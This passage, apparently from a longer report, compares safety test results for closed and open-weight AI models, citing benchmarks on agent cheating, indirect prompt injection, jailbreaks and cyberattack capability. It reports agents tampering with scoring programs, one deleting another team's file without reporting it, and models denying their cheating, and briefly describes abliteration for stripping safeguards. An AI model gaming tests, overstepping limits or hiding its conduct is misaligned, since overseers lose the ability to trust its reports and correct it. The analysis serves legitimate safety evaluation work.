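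Repairing a model also differs from repairing open-source software. A volunteer with a laptop can correct a line of code, and everyone can see what changed. Few people can retrain a large model, since even BLOOM needed a public supercomputer. Further training of a finished model takes less computing power, but it may change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

As with open models, corrections to software don't automatically reach copies that people already downloaded. Zahan and Williams cite industry figures showing that the average time to replace a vulnerable component rose from under 25 days in 2017 to over 400 days by 2024. But most people who run software have no reason to want the flaw, whereas many Stable Diffusion users deliberately kept the version with less filtering. A company that hosts its own model avoids the problem of uncorrected copies, but outsiders can't fix the model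 if the company declines to. *Increased security through open source* (2008) finds the same drawback in proprietary software.

The proprietary programs in Schryen's study are also a poor comparison for fully closed models. Microsoft kept the source code of Windows private but sold the program to millions of people, and attackers can search a program for flaws without seeing its code. A fully closed model is more like software that a company writes only for its own use, which none of these studies examined. Freund could investigate the slow logins because he had the affected software on his own computer, while the volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents had only what the agents had left on other people's websites.

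## Safety test results for closed and open-weight models

Records of software flaws are indirect evidence of whether less open AI models behave less safely. Giving closed and open-weight models the same tests is more direct. Several organisations ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and the open-weight models usually did worse. But the tests covered only closed models that testers could query, nearly all of them API models, and these differ enormously from one another.

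### How often agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results, on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. It tests how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, such as by tampering with the program that scores its work or crossing a boundary it should have respected.

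Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios set in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The table shows the main results for the 20 models tested. A lower rate is better.

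| Model | Type | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | API | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | API | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | API | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | API | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | API | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | API | 50.9% |
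| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | API | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, which include ones from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated more than most of the API models, but the two models that cheated most are closed. Cheating rates among Google's closed models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, twice the spread among the open-weight models. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, with no change in how open its models are. A developer can evidently change much of what makes an agent cheat while keeping the weights private.

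The order of the best models means little because the figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter had joined its board, so it would be good if someone else confirmed Gray Swan's finding that OpenAI's models cheat least. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This is sensible, but it makes the results harder to check.

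### Hidden instructions

Open-weight models were much worse at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open-weight. The chance was 2.3% and 2.5% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and slightly higher for the Claude models.

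These figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, so they are higher than the success rate of a single attack. If every attack succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. By this formula, a result of 94.3% implies a single-attack success rate of about 17%, and 64.7% implies about 7%. These estimates are rough because real attacks vary in strength. The gap between models is still very large, since the same formula implies that fewer than one attack in 500 would succeed against the best Gemini model.

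Google's newest models are among the best at resisting prompt injection but only average on the cheating test. A company that chose a model using only one of these tests could easily pick one that does poorly on the other.

Outsiders supply many of Gray Swan's attacks through public competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. In the latest competition, held in November, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron.

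### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four leading American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests that used public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. According to GovConExec, DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as the American ones to be hijacked by an attacker's instructions.

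One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, so CAISI was comparing countries more than degrees of openness. NIST's announcement was also plainly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to look closely at the test conditions, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

The gap was less uniform in July 2026, when CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

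| What CAISI tested | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks for each task, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software that searched for attacks suited to each model, on one task | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |
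| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building working attacks on software | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Questions with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on the request stating a criminal purpose. When CAISI gave it the technical task without stating one, it complied every time. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so counting refusals alone would have overstated how much the jailbreaks helped an attacker.

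CAISI tested the closed models with the protections that ordinary customers get, including the separate filters that some developers place around a model. It tested the open-weight models without added filters, as someone would run them after downloading them and taking no further precautions. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between the two, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the models themselves differ, because a filter may have blocked an answer that the closed model would have given.

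*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well models could attack computers, so the testers switched off the closed models' filters. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.) One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Without their filters, the closed models were more dangerous in this test, but the public cannot buy them in that form.

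CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai, but testing American models without their filters required versions that ordinary customers do not get. Open weights therefore made this part of the audit easier.

### Safeguards that users can remove

CAISI (2026) gives much the same warning as Seger and colleagues, that users can bypass an open-weight model's safeguards on their own machines, however well those safeguards performed in testing. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not try this on GLM-5.2. Its results cover only what prompting alone can achieve, so it describes them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

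This is the best evidence here for keeping weights private, but it concerns misuse by people. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on its own even though its weights are private.

Some developers now try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model before they publish it. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes Moonshot's unusually frank account of how it reduced that model's ability to write working attacks. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The released model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

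AISI has since found the model about as good at attacking three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI says this is the first open-weight model to reach that level. The filtering may have kept the model from doing better, but outsiders have no unfiltered version to compare it with. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back into the model. That takes suitable data and more work than removing a refusal, so filtering probably stops only some people.

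### How much developers disclose

If secrecy itself made models less safe, developers that disclose more might do better on safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how people use the model. The average for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

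Publishing weights did not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, though all three had released open-weight models. Anthropic, which kept its weights private, scored 46. Scores on the index depend on how much information a company discloses about a model, and a company can publish the weights while disclosing very little about how it made them.

Four companies in the index also have models in the cheating results above:

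| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Lowest cheating rate listed above, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4.1% |
| Google | 41 | 8.0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0.8% |
| xAI | 14 | 50.9% |

xAI is last on both measures. Among the other three, OpenAI disclosed the least and its model cheated the least. Four companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and the two measurements are about a year apart. Google's single transparency score also has to stand for models that cheated in anywhere from 8% to 63% of runs. The index leaves out Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, so it can't help explain the results for their open-weight models.

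### Why these scores do not show what closure does

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so if Google published Gemini 3.8 Flash tomorrow, it would cheat just as often in the same test. Any effect of closure on behaviour must be indirect, perhaps because outsiders find faults that the developer then fixes, or because a company takes more care when it knows that outsiders will examine its work. To detect such effects, a researcher would have to compare developers that are otherwise similar, which the developers in these tests are not.

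Companies that keep their weights private may also spend more on safety training, and their models would then do better on safety tests because of the spending, not the secrecy. Nobody has published the safety budgets needed to correct for this.

Differences in capability also complicate the comparison. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. A weaker model might be easier to trick but worse at finding ways to cheat, so it is unclear which way the gap biases the results. CAISI did test Claude Opus 4.6, which roughly matches GLM-5.2 in hacking ability, but with its developer's filters in place.

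The choice of test matters at least as much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. In the same month, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions did not prohibit cheating, 37.1% of passing runs involved it. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The 37.1% is a share of passing runs only, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

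Kouremetis also shows that results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Stern instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to. Models may therefore rank differently under a different set of prompts.

The most serious gap is that no public comparison includes fully closed models. METR tested internal models at four companies but avoided inviting comparisons between them. Fully closed models may not resemble the models in public comparisons, because a company that finds serious misbehaviour in a model has good reason not to sell it. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face never went on sale, so nobody could have learned of the danger from a ranking of products.

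### A study that would do better

Testers could separate the effects of filters from those of the models at little expense by running every model twice, once with the same filter and once with none. They could also compare open-weight and API models from the same company, such as gpt-oss and OpenAI's commercial models, whose developers share managers and safety staff. The open-weight model will often be smaller, so testers would need to choose a commercial model of similar ability.

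Neither comparison would show whether outside scrutiny makes a model safer. A study has to vary the amount of scrutiny to show that. A company trains too few frontier models to open half of them at random, but it could randomly choose which kinds of fault outsiders examine in a single model.

Suppose a company and an outside evaluator list 60 kinds of fault before a model's release, such as deleting another team's files or obeying instructions hidden in an email. The company's usual testers look for all 60. Company staff spend an extra 500 hours looking for 20 of them, chosen at random. Outsiders with the same access to the model and its records spend an extra 500 hours on another 20, and the last 20 get no extra attention. The company repairs what it can. A second evaluator, who does not know which faults were in which group, then measures how often the model still commits each fault in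 new tests.

If the two groups with extra hours improved equally, the extra time would explain the benefit, rather than the outsiders' independence. If the outsiders' group improved more, the company could repeat the exercise with two teams of outsiders, one from AI research and one from a mix of fields, to see whether variety helps. Varying the teams' access would show whether they needed the weights or whether querying the model was enough.

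Some repairs for one kind of fault would also fix others, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Sixty kinds of fault might also be too few to reveal a modest difference. But outsiders could do all this under contract, on a model that the public never gets to use. The study would count faults found and fixed, but to learn whether the repairs prevented harm, the company would have to record incidents for months afterwards and let someone else read the record.
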